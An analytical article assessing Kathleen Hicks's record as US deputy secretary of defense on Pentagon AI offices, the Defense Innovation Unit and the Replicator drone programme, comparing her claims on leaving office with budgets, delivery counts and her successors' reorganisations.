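# Kathleen Hicks's Legacy on Pentagon AI and Autonomous Systems: Claims, Criticisms and What Survived

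## What Hicks was responsible for and what she claimed on leaving office

Kathleen Hicks was US deputy secretary of defense, the second-ranking post in the Department of Defense, from 9 February 2021 to 20 January 2025. Most people call the department the Pentagon, and the Trump administration also calls it the Department of War. According to her official biography, the Department of Defense's *Kathleen H. Hicks*, she started there as a management intern in 1993, stayed until 2006, and returned from 2009 to 2013 for senior jobs in strategy and policy. As deputy secretary, she made new technology a main concern. According to DefenseScoop's *Kathleen Hicks*, a profile on a trade news site, she played a leading part in creating the Pentagon's AI office and in launching a programme to field thousands of drones.

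The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which dates from 2022, has the job of speeding the military's use of data and AI. Hicks announced Replicator, the drone programme, in August 2023. She promised to field, within 18 to 24 months, thousands of "attritable" autonomous systems, meaning ones cheap enough that commanders can accept losing them. Fielding means putting working systems in the hands of troops, which comes after choosing, ordering and receiving them. Much of the daily work on Replicator fell to the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which the Pentagon founded in 2015 to bring commercial technology into the military. During Hicks's tenure, the Pentagon also gathered its principles, reviews and tests for military AI under the name "responsible AI", and in January 2023 it updated Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapon systems.

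### What a deputy secretary can and cannot order

The deputy secretary runs the Pentagon's day-to-day business, carries out the secretary's priorities and manages the budget, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's description of the job when the investor Stephen Feinberg succeeded Hicks in March 2025. The post carries a lot of authority inside the Pentagon because, as *Move Fast and Scale* points out, only the secretary and the deputy rank above all the other civilian and military officials. That history of Replicator, which Hicks published in June 2026 with her former speechwriter, Aaron Sherman, is the fullest account of how she used the post.

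Some of Hicks's actions required little more than an order. In spring 2021 she ordered the Pentagon's many offices to make their data visible, accessible and secure. A few months later she sent small teams of data and AI specialists to the combatant commands, the headquarters that would direct forces in a war. She also decided which systems went into Replicator, and for the second batch she told the services and commands to pay for most of the systems they nominated. She and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who could speed the approval of military requirements, chaired the Deputy's Innovation Steering Group (DISG), the senior committee that oversaw Replicator.

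The Army, Navy and Air Force run their own programmes for buying equipment, and a reorganisation that the Pentagon was still absorbing when Hicks arrived had shifted more oversight of procurement to them from the secretary's office. In July 2023, a month before Hicks announced Replicator, Senate appropriators wrote that delegating authority to the services had generally produced faster and sounder decisions. They also rejected giving the Pentagon blanket permission to start new programmes outside the normal budget review. House appropriators, by contrast, wanted to give DIU more money with fewer conditions. Hicks and her team concluded that the services would have to carry out Replicator's purchases, with DIU bringing the parties together and the deputy secretary overseeing the result.

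Congress also decides what the money is for. The Pentagon can move funds from one purpose to another, which is called reprogramming, but above a set amount it needs congressional approval. When lawmakers miss the start of the fiscal year, they usually pass a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that largely freezes spending at the previous year's amounts and purposes. By Hicks and Sherman's count, the Pentagon spent nearly five years under such laws between 2011 and the launch of Replicator. The 2024 defence appropriation arrived six months late, and Congress passed no regular appropriation for 2025. A deputy can write a priority into the budget request, and Hicks did, but she could not make Congress enact the request on time.

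These divided powers help to explain why equipment is slow to reach troops. *The Pentagon's 'Replicator' drone bonanza faces an uncertain future* (Air Force Times, 2025) reports that equipment often reaches them more than ten years after the contract is signed. Before the contract, identifying a need, confirming it and choosing something to meet it can take one or two years, because a combatant command, the Joint Staff and a military service each check the requirement in turn. Planning a budget and getting it through Congress normally takes another two years.

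A project already under way can still fail between stages. Defence officials call these gaps "valleys of death", and a mapping exercise that Hicks ordered in 2021 found them between basic research and advanced development, between a prototype and a funded programme, and between that programme and production in quantity. Testers, budget officials, information officers and others can each stop a project, but none can push it through alone. Requirements also change during development. Hicks and Sherman cite a Navy drone meant to fly from aircraft carriers for surveillance and strike, which became a refuelling tanker after more than a decade of development and several changes of mind.

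The Pentagon moved faster under Robert Gates, defense secretary from 2006 to 2011, when it rushed thousands of mine-resistant vehicles to Iraq and Afghanistan. But Gates had a war, proven technology and what the programme's Marine Corps manager called "an almost unlimited budget". Hicks sought similar speed in peacetime, with less mature technology and hardly any new money, so it is fair to judge her partly on what the post allowed. The results she announced as the Pentagon's were also seldom hers alone, since the services ran the programmes and Congress paid for them.

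### The final speeches

Hicks first contacted the lead of Donald Trump's transition team on 13 December 2024, and her priorities were the same as on her first day, her spokesman, Eric Pahon, said, according to DefenseScoop's *What Deputy Defense Secretary Hicks is prioritizing during the presidential transition*. On 10 January 2025 she gave her final major speech, at the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies (SAIS) in Washington. The speech was about competition with China, and she discussed AI and drones as part of that subject.

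Hicks said four years of work had produced "a more modernized, lethal, agile force" and listed equipment to support this broad claim. Breaking Defense's *Words matter, and other advice for Trump's incoming team* highlighted two existing weapons from her list, a remotely operated launcher vehicle for the Marine Corps and the Army's Typhon missile system, along with the Air Force's plans for semi-autonomous aircraft to fly beside crewed ones. She was more specific about Replicator, saying that it was "on track to meet our stated goal". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Final Speech, Hicks Touts Work to Thwart China's A2/AD Strategy* reported that she and other officials expected it to do so that summer. This was her most checkable claim that day, but it was a forecast about a goal still about seven months away.

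In the rest of the speech, Hicks offered four lessons, which Olay reported for the Pentagon's own news service in *Hicks Outlines Plan Tied to Strategic Competition With China*. She advised officials to keep to their top priority, which for her meant China, even when crises arise elsewhere, and to treat execution and delivery as paramount. She also urged them to use American advantages, including allies, private companies, universities and cooperation with Congress, and to watch their own words and actions, because Beijing might misread preparations for defence as preparations for attack. In the lesson on delivery, she warned that China copies quickly, so the United States can reveal a long-term investment only once. She later used much the same reasoning to explain why the public learned so little about Replicator.

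Three days later she spoke to the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon led by the former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg. She said she was "deeply proud" of "substantially lowering barriers to innovation" (Defense Innovation Board, 2025). As evidence she named three trial runs, which she called pathfinders, meant to show the rest of the Pentagon what it could do: a fund for joint experiments that began in 2021, a 2022 scheme to unblock promising programmes, and Replicator. She also pointed to a stronger DIU, a new office lending money to makers of critical technologies, and the Pentagon's first chief talent management officer.

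Hicks also said that at least $375 billion had gone to nontraditional defence companies in four years. Combined spending on research, development and procurement, she said, had passed $1.2 trillion, more after inflation than in any four-year period of the Cold War. The larger figure covers every kind of military technology, from submarines to software, so it doesn't measure progress on AI or autonomy. Neither figure shows how much equipment arrived, or how soon.

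Hicks offered the board five "insights". Innovation has to be everyone's job, including Congress's, because a single owner gives everyone else an excuse. Execution matters more than vision. Reformers have more allies in the bureaucracy than they think, including some in its "frozen middle". Moving fast does not justify breaking the law or the public's trust, and doing so makes life harder for later reformers. No success is permanent, because technology and rivals keep moving.

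### What the board said the same afternoon

Before Hicks joined the meeting, the board had approved two reports that described the Pentagon much more harshly. Mac Thornberry, a former Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, presented *A Pathway to Scaling Unmanned Weapons Systems*. Summarizing it, he called the Pentagon "too rigid, too bureaucratic, and most of all too slow" and said small steps would neither deter nor win a great-power war.

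Thornberry's remedy was to buy a large number of drones immediately rather than wait for the perfect model. The armed forces needed enough drones to practise with before they could work out tactics, training and organisation, but they would not order that many until they knew how they would use them. He wanted flexible funding for the purchases, because companies will not invest on the basis of a press release, and he wanted supply chains fixed and contracts awarded with speed of delivery in mind. He also wanted someone with the power to push each effort forward. Hicks had done that for Replicator, he said, but no deputy secretary could be so closely involved in every programme. If Replicator advanced because the Pentagon's second-ranking official kept pushing it, its progress was weak evidence that the ordinary system had changed.

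The other report, *Scaling Nontraditional Defense Innovation*, drew on meetings with more than 200 officials, soldiers, academics and people from industry. Gilda Barabino, who presented it, said the Pentagon still could not test, buy and field emerging technology within weeks or months, and that American troops risked defeat as a result. The board wanted DIU to become an adequately staffed entry point for commercial companies, and a significant share of research and testing money to be taken out of the normal budget process. It also asked the Pentagon to commit to fielding five to ten "game-changing" capabilities by 2027.

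Bloomberg was kinder, saying that the Pentagon had "come a long way" on data, procurement and work with private companies, and that by the end of 2024 it had implemented 40 percent of the board's initial recommendations. The board had made more than 150 recommendations in two and a half years, but Bloomberg did not say how many of them counted as initial or which ones the Pentagon had adopted. That makes it hard to judge the Pentagon's progress from the percentage, which would count a changed form the same as a changed budget process.

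Nobody put the criticisms to Hicks, who spoke after a break and received no questions when Bloomberg invited them. Still, Hicks and her critics agreed more than their tone suggests. Thornberry said the problem was people, processes and organisational behaviour more than technology. Hicks called the adoption of innovation "fundamentally a change management problem" and said the seven most damaging words she heard in the building were "this is how we've always done it". She criticised the "casual use" of continuing resolutions, and he asked for money that managers could redirect quickly. She also conceded that the Pentagon was "woefully behind the private sector" in managing talent and had only begun to speed up hiring and security clearances.

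Hicks compared the Pentagon of January 2025 with the one she had found in 2021, and by that measure lower barriers were an achievement. The board instead compared it with the pace of the war in Ukraine and with what a war in Asia might demand. Both descriptions can be true, but only the board's bears on whether the improvement was enough.

### The interview and the later accounts

The closest thing to an exit interview appeared the next day, in the article on Replicator that Air Force Times carried. Hicks had called the programme's success a referendum on her leadership. In the interview she argued that this success had depended on a good reputation inside the Pentagon, and that a further year of quiet work had also won over Congress and the press. Her staff told the reporter that critics of Replicator's size had missed its purpose, which was to teach the Pentagon a new way of buying. That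 defence has some force, but in August 2023 Hicks had pledged thousands of drones as well as a faster method, and the method alone does not fulfil that pledge. Christian Brose, an executive at the drone maker Anduril, gave her credit for starting and hoped that her successors would supply "the real scale".

Her later accounts are more detailed and in places more confident. *Kathleen Hicks*, a biography from Harvard's Belfer Center, repeats the $375 billion figure and adds that she tripled investment in AI. It also describes her as a board member and strategic adviser in the private sector. Such roles are common among former officials, but they are relevant when she writes about defence companies.

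The 2026 history gives figures that come closer to measuring results than spending totals do. Of the first 23 projects that the experimentation fund tested in the field, nine moved on to the services for further development and production, though this did not mean they had been fielded. The unblocking scheme brought selected programmes forward by two to four years on average, but officials had picked those programmes because they looked promising.

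Hicks and Sherman's history is hard to replace as a source on motives and the sequence of events. They explain that Hicks involved few people before the announcement because she had watched colleagues dilute other leaders' ideas, and they explain why she launched Replicator before choosing any systems. They also admit mistakes, and such admissions are more credible than praise. DIU lacked the authority to classify information, a problem they say they should have foreseen. Being open about the cost sooner might have spared them some of the criticism.

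The history also defends its authors' own work, and hindsight has probably made events look more orderly than they were. It describes a small team checking the technology, funding, oversight and communications before Hicks went ahead. The January 2025 article, which drew on interviews with people in the programme, says her staff did not fully know how Replicator would work when she announced it. The accounts are compatible, since a team can have a cost estimate and a committee charter and still be improvising, but they leave different impressions. The history also contains slips of detail, such as placing the steering group's first meeting on Replicator in September 2025, when its own chronology requires 2023.

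Access is a harder limit, because many details of Replicator are classified and outsiders cannot check much of what the authors remember. The authors became outsiders themselves on 20 January 2025, and they acknowledge that they rely on public statements, press reports and budget documents for everything after that date. They estimate that a law of July 2025 put between $4 billion and $8 billion into expanding the kinds of systems Replicator had bought, but they based this figure on their own reading of which budget lines were relevant and expect no official to confirm it. They also write that they "cannot say for sure" whether industry had delivered enough by the end of August 2025 to keep Hicks's promise, and that if it had not, they cannot say why.

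## The AI office and the Defense Innovation Unit

The offices Hicks built or strengthened are easier to check than Replicator because officials set them up and later moved them through public memos and laws. Hicks largely created CDAO, and she helped raise the rank and budget of DIU, which already existed.

### How CDAO came together

The Pentagon was already working on AI when Hicks arrived. Project Maven, its best-known attempt to put AI to military use, began in 2017, and its first central AI office, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, followed in 2018. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), that centre reported to the Pentagon's chief information officer and coordinated AI projects worth more than $15 million a year. The Pentagon also had a shared data and analytics platform called Advana. Hicks and Sherman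 acknowledge building on the work of the two previous administrations.

Hicks started with data, which the Pentagon kept in many separate systems. Her orders of spring 2021, known as the "data decrees", were meant to let analysts find other offices' records, understand them and combine them with their own. Orders alone could not achieve that, and in 2022 Hicks still described the Pentagon as "under-gunned" in analysis for an organisation of its size, as Joint Base San Antonio reported.

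Hicks then sent teams of specialists to the combatant commands under the AI and Data Acceleration initiative. The idea came from David Spirk, the chief data officer, and Radha Plumb, then her chief of staff. Central funds paid for the teams, which worked on the data and AI projects that each headquarters considered most urgent. Hicks thought commanders would push for change once they had a tool they could "not live without".

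On 8 December 2021 Hicks ordered the creation of CDAO. It combined the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center with the Advana programme, the chief data officer's staff and the Defense Digital Service, a team of software specialists, according to DefenseScoop's *CDAO, the Pentagon’s AI-accelerating office, undergoing restructuring before presidential transition*. The biggest change was that the new office's chief would report directly to the deputy secretary. Hicks and Sherman credit Lloyd Austin, the defense secretary, with creating CDAO, but she issued the founding memo. A second memo, in February 2022, made the office responsible for writing policy on data and AI, removing obstacles to their use, building shared digital infrastructure and spreading proven tools. Because of a 2019 law, the chief data officer worked with CDAO but still reported through the chief information officer.

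### What users got from it

By the end of 2022 the Pentagon had signed contracts with four commercial cloud providers, from which military offices could rent computing power and storage. Plumb, then CDAO's chief, described other services in *AI Transformation at the DOD* (July 2024), a public interview at CSIS, a Washington think tank where Hicks had once worked. One was SUNet, a controlled environment in which companies could test their software on real, unclassified military data. Her interviewer, Gregory Allen, who had also worked at the Pentagon, recalled how hard it had been for private companies to run their algorithms on such data. SUNet was older than CDAO, so Hicks's contribution was to keep funding it and to build on it.

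The newer part was Alpha-1, which brought together labelled data, computing power and testing for developers of autonomous systems. Military programmes working on autonomy could use these at CDAO's expense, though Plumb expected the services to share the cost if demand grew. She said CDAO would seldom choose the applications itself, because it was further from the troops than the services and commands were.

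The Pentagon first assigned its generative AI work to Task Force Lima. Plumb closed the task force in December 2024 and replaced it with the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell. She said the task force had found an urgent need to identify useful systems faster and create a way to expand their use. The cell would therefore run pilots with a small core team, and a second team would expand the successful ones. CDAO had also paid for early access to a language-model translation service that two military services had planned to buy later. Plumb said this spared them a two-year wait. But the cloud test areas where approved staff could experiment with generative AI were not due to open until January 2025, the month Hicks left.

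By December 2024 CDAO had extended the Maven Smart System to several combatant commands. The system, built by the software company Palantir, helps commanders combine intelligence, follow events on a battlefield and direct forces. CDAO had not yet moved it from the team that developed such tools quickly to the one that ran permanent platforms, and Plumb could not say when that would happen. Hicks's mapping exercise had found the same gap between working prototypes and established programmes in 2021.

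### The money and the management

Hicks's claim to have tripled investment in AI is hard to test because the Belfer Center biography gives no starting year or amount and does not define AI investment. For fiscal 2025, CDAO requested about $650 million for research, development and testing, including $198 million for shared foundations such as SUNet and $150 million for the kind of development support Alpha-1 offered. Allen asked Plumb whether that was enough for an organisation with three million people and a budget of more than $800 billion. She called it "seed money" and said the military services held most of the investment.

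Her answer also shows why CDAO's budget isn't enough to settle the question, because it leaves out most of what the Pentagon spends on AI. The claim may well be true, but $650 million was less than a tenth of one percent of the Pentagon's budget, so the amount could still be small even after tripling.

Craig Martell, CDAO's first permanent chief, came from the ride-hailing company Lyft in April 2022 and left in early 2024. Plumb took over, "put a lot of things on hold" while she reviewed the office, and transferred many powers to herself. Her reorganisation was due to take full effect by 6 January 2025, two weeks before Hicks's term ended. It combined user support and the running of platforms such as Advana in one directorate, and had the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell and a similar team for command-and-control software report directly to the chief.

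Plumb defended restructuring the office just before handing it over, although a new chief might have undone the work at once. She said that nearly all the staff were career officials who would stay, and that "we can't lose time during a baton pass". An organisation chart dated 13 February (CDAO, 2025) partly supports her, because it still shows her directorate, both rapid teams and the experts placed with the commands. However, CDAO had spent much of 2024 deciding how to organise itself.

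### DIU's promotion

DIU had good contacts with technology companies but little power inside the Pentagon. During Hicks's first two years it reported to the under secretary for research and engineering, and its supporters complained of neglect. According to the Congressional Research Service, senior defence officials reportedly said this reporting arrangement had "impeded its influence".

In April 2023 Austin made DIU's director report directly to him and gave the job to Doug Beck, a former Apple executive and Navy reservist. Beck had 90 days to assess the unit and propose a plan, which became known as "DIU 3.0". He wanted to focus on a few high-priority needs shared by the military services, and to get commercial technology to troops faster and in much larger quantities. Congress then wrote the new reporting line into law, requiring the director to answer to the secretary "without intervening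 authority".

When Beck started, Congress was proposing nearly $1 billion for DIU, according to Albon (2025) in *Defense Innovation Unit head Doug Beck resigns*, and the final sum for fiscal 2024 was $983 million. Some of it was "colorless money", which DIU could spend on research, procurement or maintenance, whereas most defence funds are tied to one of these purposes. House appropriators were the main supporters, and in return they expected DIU to be open with them about its spending.

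Hicks deserves some credit for this, though Austin made the appointment and Congress supplied the money and the legal protection. Days before Hicks left, Albon (2025) reported in *Trump’s Pentagon should expand innovation hub, tech panel says* that the Defense Innovation Board still wanted a bigger budget and more infrastructure for the unit.

### Two schemes for moving projects along

The Rapid Defense Experimentation Reserve took on projects that mattered to the whole force but not enough to any single service. Projects competed for a place in joint field experiments, and those that looked most useful got higher priority in the 2024 and 2025 budget requests than one service might have given them. Hicks and Sherman report that nine of 23 projects moved on to the services, a transition rate of 39 percent. Their one example is a Marine Corps family of targeting systems that the reserve brought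 forward by five years. They give no rate for comparable projects outside the reserve, so it is unclear how many of the nine would have moved on anyway. A high rate is also not necessarily good, because experiments are partly meant to weed out ideas that don't work.

The Competitive Advantage Pathfinders, which began in April 2022, dealt with programmes already under way. William LaPlante, the under secretary for acquisition, soon took charge of a team that picked promising programmes behind on budget or schedule and removed the internal rules and procedures holding them up. The average gain of two to four years is impressive, but if the team measured it against schedules that had already slipped, some of that gain only made up for earlier delays.

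The Pathfinders also changed how Hicks's office thought about reform. In 2021 a steering group had identified more than 40 barriers to innovation and assigned senior officials to fix them. Joy Shanaberger, Hicks's adviser on innovation, noticed that the Pathfinders got results faster than this effort to fix barriers one by one. In June 2023 she proposed that Hicks stake her reform effort on delivering one capability quickly, and that proposal became Replicator.

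### What the $375 billion counts

Hicks's figure for spending with nontraditional defence companies is only a loose measure of how far the Pentagon had opened up to start-ups, because the legal definition covers many other companies. A company is nontraditional if, for at least a year before the Pentagon seeks suppliers, it has done no defence work subject to full cost accounting standards, the detailed federal rules on how contractors record and charge their costs. EnvZone's *How the DoD is Expanding Opportunities for Non-Traditional Defense Contractors* lists the usual ways to qualify: being a small business, selling only on commercial terms, working only under competitive fixed-price contracts, or having done less than $50 million of covered work in the previous accounting period.

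The test therefore depends on a company's accounting obligations, not its age, size or technology. A large, long-established supplier of ordinary commercial goods can qualify, and a young drone maker could stop qualifying if it won a big enough contract that carried those obligations.

The Pentagon often uses other transaction agreements, which avoid many of the normal procurement rules, to attract commercial technology companies. In a speech before she left office, Hicks put the total for such agreements since January 2021 at $44 billion, 61 percent more than at the same point in the previous administration, according to Executive Gov's *Kathleen Hicks Says DOD Working to Evolve Acquisition Pathways, Contracting Tools*. Even if nontraditional companies had received all of that, it would be less than an eighth of the $375 billion (about $94 billion a year) that went to them. Most of the money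 must have reached them in other ways, including ordinary purchases.

The biography also wrongly calls $375 billion a "share" of defence business. It is a total, and without the total for the previous four years it doesn't show whether these companies were gaining ground. Eight days after Hicks left, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, gave senators a bleaker figure. He said that 86 percent of spending on major weapons went to defence specialists, up from 6 percent during the Cold War, according to the transcript of the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on Defense Innovation and Acquisition Reform* (2025). Palantir stands to gain from the reforms he recommended. His figure covers only major weapons, so it and Hicks's can both be right.

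The figures for faster buying are better evidence of change, although they measure use more than results. The Department of War reported Hicks as saying that more than 200 programmes had used two quicker routes for buying equipment and software. She said that nearly 40 percent of the $57 billion spent through these routes since they began was spent in fiscal 2024, and that some programmes had cut as much as six years from their delivery times. Greg Williams of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, wrote that "the jury is still out" on whether other transaction agreements produce better outcomes, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon, Congress Push Military Acquisition Changes*.

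### What her successors kept, changed and ended

CDAO reported directly to the deputy secretary for less than four years. On 14 August 2025 Stephen Feinberg, Hicks's successor, placed the office under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, with immediate effect. He also ordered three major reviews of the Pentagon's AI work, due within 60 to 120 days, as Breaking Defense (2025) reported. According to CDAO (2025), the official reason for the move was to speed up the use of AI across the Pentagon by joining research to deployment.

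The Congressional Research Service called the move "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said troops would conclude that AI "isn't a priority". His prediction looks wrong about AI, because Hicks's successors have promoted it hard, but he had a point about the office's independence.

Some people outside the administration welcomed a firmer hierarchy. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms*, Mike Brown, a former DIU director, said that bodies such as DIU and CDAO had lacked a clear focus and that the Pentagon had let "1,000 flowers bloom". Hicks had strengthened several of these bodies but had not put any single official below her in charge of them all. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, gave Michael that role. The Department of War's *Overhaul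 of the DoW’s Innovation Ecosystem* places DIU, CDAO and four other organisations under him and names Cameron Stanley as CDAO's new chief.

DIU kept more of its independence. Beck resigned in August 2025, eleven days after Feinberg's memo, and neither he nor the Pentagon explained why at the time. In January 2026 Hegseth appointed Owen West to succeed him and made DIU a field activity, a formal status for bodies serving all the military branches. The Department of War's *Transforming the Defense Innovation Ecosystem to Accelerate Warfighting Advantage* (2026) also removed the Strategic Capabilities Office's separate seat among the secretary's principal advisers. DefenseScoop reported that DIU's director kept a seat among them and a direct line to the secretary, although the unit now worked within Michael's organisation.

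The difference probably stems from the law that Congress passed in Hicks's time. A memo was enough to move CDAO, but Hegseth's reform had to allow for the DIU director's statutory duties. The arrangement remains ambiguous, since Michael (2026) told a House subcommittee in May that both DIU and CDAO had come "under my leadership". The Congressional Research Service has suggested that lawmakers could consider giving CDAO a reporting line like DIU's.

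DIU had seven priorities, including AI, space, cyber and energy, according to Bennet (2026) in *New DIU Director Owen West Leading Agency's Tech Priority Realignment*. West cut them to three: drones, autonomous warfare and "kill webs" (networks that link sensors to weapons). Beck had also wanted a narrower focus, but West went much further, and AI no longer has its own portfolio. In October 2026 West took leave to run a new Pentagon office for unmanned systems. His deputy, Travis Metz, a former venture investor, became acting director and reports to Hegseth, according to Vincent (2026) in *Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes ‘leave of absence’*.

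CDAO's main programmes have survived better than its rank within the Pentagon. Pentagon leaders have ordered that Maven become a formal programme of record, with an established place in the budget, a step for which Plumb could not give a date. Maven's use has grown quickly in 2026. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) explains that the Pentagon has reorganised Advana, giving financial management its own track and creating a separate team to standardise data access for AI agents. Vincent's *An early look at the Pentagon’s plan to deliver AI at scale* (2025) describes Michael's December 2025 plan to supply commercial AI directly to users. The plan shares an aim with Plumb's rapid cell but is far more ambitious.

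On 13 November 2026 the Pentagon renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, after President Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence". According to the announcement, carried in Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), existing programmes and partnerships would continue, and the programmes the office supports include Maven and the War Data Platform.

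The office has also become harder to examine. Vincent (2026) found in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that its website, which used to list senior officials, now names only Stanley and his deputy, Andy Mapes. Pentagon spokespeople would not say who runs Maven, and an anonymous source suggested that several senior posts were empty. If they were, the turnover problem CDAO had under Hicks has continued.

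Task Force Lima ended under Hicks. The fate of the experimentation reserve and the Pathfinders is less clear. Neither is among the six organisations in Hegseth's overhaul, but both were ways of choosing and helping projects, with no permanent office for a successor to move or close. The Pathfinders relied on backing from the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and a new deputy could let that backing lapse without issuing an order.

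## Replicator: the promise, the deliveries and the handover

When Hicks announced Replicator on 28 August 2023, she promised that the Pentagon would field "multiple thousands" of attritable autonomous systems, in several domains such as air and sea, within 18 to 24 months, or by the end of August 2025 at the latest. She also promised that it would develop a purchasing process it could reuse for other urgent needs. The systems were mainly for Indo-Pacific Command, the headquarters that would direct a war with China, and Hicks hoped their numbers would offset China's advantage in ships, missiles and people.

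That November she told reporters to judge the result by whether the Pentagon would "field, within 18 to 24 months, thousands of attritable autonomous systems" and could then explain how it had reduced the risks of doing so, according to the Department of Defense's *Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks Media Round Table*. Choosing, ordering or even receiving the drones would not meet that test.

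### How officials sped up the choice

On the day of the announcement, Hicks also issued a new charter for DISG. The committee would take on one operational gap at a time, for 18 months. Each gap had to matter to the joint force, be closing too slowly, need filling before a full budget-planning cycle ended, and be one that commercial technology might help with. Leaders across the Pentagon had agreed to the charter, but it didn't mention the name Replicator or the choice of drones as the first gap. Hicks and Sherman treat their agreement as consent to the concept. That is generous, because these officials had approved a procedure without knowing what they would have to buy under it.

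The military services and other parts of the Pentagon nominated systems, and DIU's staff matched them to commanders' needs. The staff also checked how many units factories could make, estimated the cost of each and looked for existing contracts that could speed up the purchase. DISG met quarterly. Below it, a working group under DIU's director, Doug Beck, met about monthly, and smaller teams met daily or weekly. Aditi Kumar, who moved from the Pentagon's acquisition office to become Beck's deputy, helped build up what Hicks called the "engine room".

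Most of the time saved came from running approvals in parallel. Officials who normally review a requirement one after another settled it together on a secure call, so Hicks could approve the first batch of systems in December 2023, less than four months after the launch.

*Is Replicator Replicable?*, a study by three Harvard students (Haley, Harteveldt and Kessler, 2025), reports that DIU sometimes started buying first and then asked the Joint Staff to find already approved requirements that fitted the purchases. The students say this is common in rapid buying and carried little risk here because the products were largely commercial.

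The Pentagon named one system from the first batch in May 2024, AeroVironment's Switchblade 600, a drone that circles before diving into its target. Hicks approved a second batch that summer, and the Pentagon announced it in November. It included Anduril's Altius-600, another attack drone, and two small surveillance drones, Anduril's Ghost-X and Performance Drone Works' C-100. It also put more emphasis on software, particularly for communications and for getting different drones to work together. Replicator also covered uncrewed boats and the Air Force's Enterprise Test Vehicle. By November more than 30 companies had won contracts, three-quarters of them nontraditional defence contractors.

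### Following the money

Hicks told reporters in November 2023 that "the money is in the programs," meaning that Replicator would speed up purchases the services had already planned. In March 2024 she put its cost at about $1 billion, split evenly between fiscal 2024 and 2025, Inside Defense reported.

Hicks and Sherman write that Hicks had earlier described the cost as "about 0.5 percent" of the defence budget. Her actual words were "less than 0.5 percent", which is also the wording in the Defense Writers Group (2023) transcript of the same session. Half a percent of a budget of roughly $850 billion is $4.25 billion, whereas $500 million a year is about 0.06 percent. By the summer of 2024, Hicks was putting the cost at 0.059 percent, according to Breaking Defense.

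Defense News reported in January 2025 that the Pentagon planned to buy 2,500 to 3,000 systems, more than half of them Switchblade 600s. Dividing $1 billion by those numbers gives roughly $330,000 to $400,000 each. This average is crude, because the $1 billion also covered software and making the systems work together, and a boat costs more than a small surveillance drone. Hicks had said units would cost "tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars", and the average falls near the top of that range.

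Finding the first $500 million took months. Hicks's team had expected to use the 2024 budget, but Congress still had not passed it that winter, so the Pentagon asked to reprogram money from the year before. Haley and colleagues put the request at $300 million. For 2024, the Pentagon needed approval from the leaders of four congressional committees to move more than $15 million or 20 percent of a budget line, whichever was less. Mike Gallagher, the Republican who chaired the House Armed Services Committee's hearing on Replicator in October 2023, had warned against taking money from long-range missiles. Hicks assured him she would not, and the Pentagon offered money from accounts that were being spent too slowly.

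Senate appropriators then cancelled the funding lines the Pentagon had offered and put the money straight into the 2024 appropriation, without waiting for all four committees to finish their reviews. The law's explanatory statement listed only "more than $200,000,000" for Replicator. Congress and the Pentagon had agreed to publish a figure below the real total so that nobody could work out which drones the Pentagon was buying.

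The second $500 million was harder to secure, because a continuing resolution covered all of fiscal 2025. A July 2025 law provided $500 million to prevent delays in delivering attritable systems, which Hicks and Sherman say filled the gap. But the law passed less than two months before the deadline, too late to pay for many drones that could arrive in time.

Hicks told whoever nominated a system for the second batch to fund it, except for the shared software. DIU paid for the first round of solicitations for almost all of the new systems. Hicks and Sherman say the nominators didn't seem to mind and that paying gave them a stake in the result. Haley and colleagues found less goodwill overall, with resistance peaking when the services discovered they would pay for much of Replicator at the expense of other programmes.

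### How many drones arrived

The first systems reached troops in May 2024, though Hicks would not identify them or say where they had gone, according to Defense Daily's *First Replicator Unmanned Systems Delivered ‘Earlier This Month,’ Hicks Says*. That August she said the first units had finished training with their new equipment and that Replicator was "on track" for multiple thousands of systems by the end of August 2025, according to Air University's *Defense Community Increasing Pace of Innovation, Hicks Says*. She repeated the forecast in January 2025, just before leaving office.

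Hegseth, the new defense secretary, also praised Replicator, telling senators in June 2025 that it had made "enormous strides toward delivering and fielding multiple thousands of unmanned systems". His praise is useful evidence because he had no political reason to flatter the previous administration, but his statement doesn't specify how many systems had been delivered.

T. S. Allen, who directed DIU's drone programme until August 2025, gave the only public count. At Brookings' *Replicator and Beyond* discussion that month, he said that "hundreds" of systems had been delivered by the time he left, that thousands more were on contract and that they were "still rolling off the assembly line". If "multiple thousands" means at least 2,000, the Pentagon needed more than 1,000 further systems in the last two or three months before the deadline, after receiving only hundreds in the previous thirteen.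 It more likely than not missed the deadline, although production does speed up and DIU was still reporting that it was on track.

In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Replicator was falling behind. It said that some of the systems were unreliable, too costly or not ready, and that the Pentagon lacked the software to control the drones. Hicks and Sherman say one possible cause of delay was that high winds and wildfires in southern California interrupted production early in 2025 at AeroVironment, which was to supply more than half of the planned systems. They also note that AeroVironment was only one of several suppliers.

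Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of Indo-Pacific Command, whose forces were Replicator's main customer, made the most encouraging later statement. In December 2025 he said that Replicator was "very much alive" and that his command was using it in exercises. That is good evidence that some systems had been fielded, but he gave no number. The public record indicates that thousands of systems were ordered and hundreds were delivered by June 2025, but not how many were fielded. The quantities are classified, and neither Hicks nor her successors have published a final total.

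### The criticisms and the replies

Industry was the first to complain about secrecy. In December 2023, days after Hicks met technology executives in California, Politico quoted several of them anonymously under a headline that called the plans "disorganized and confusing". Christian Brose of Anduril publicly rebuked them for criticising people who were trying to do what the industry had asked for. Anduril later supplied two of the drones the Pentagon named.

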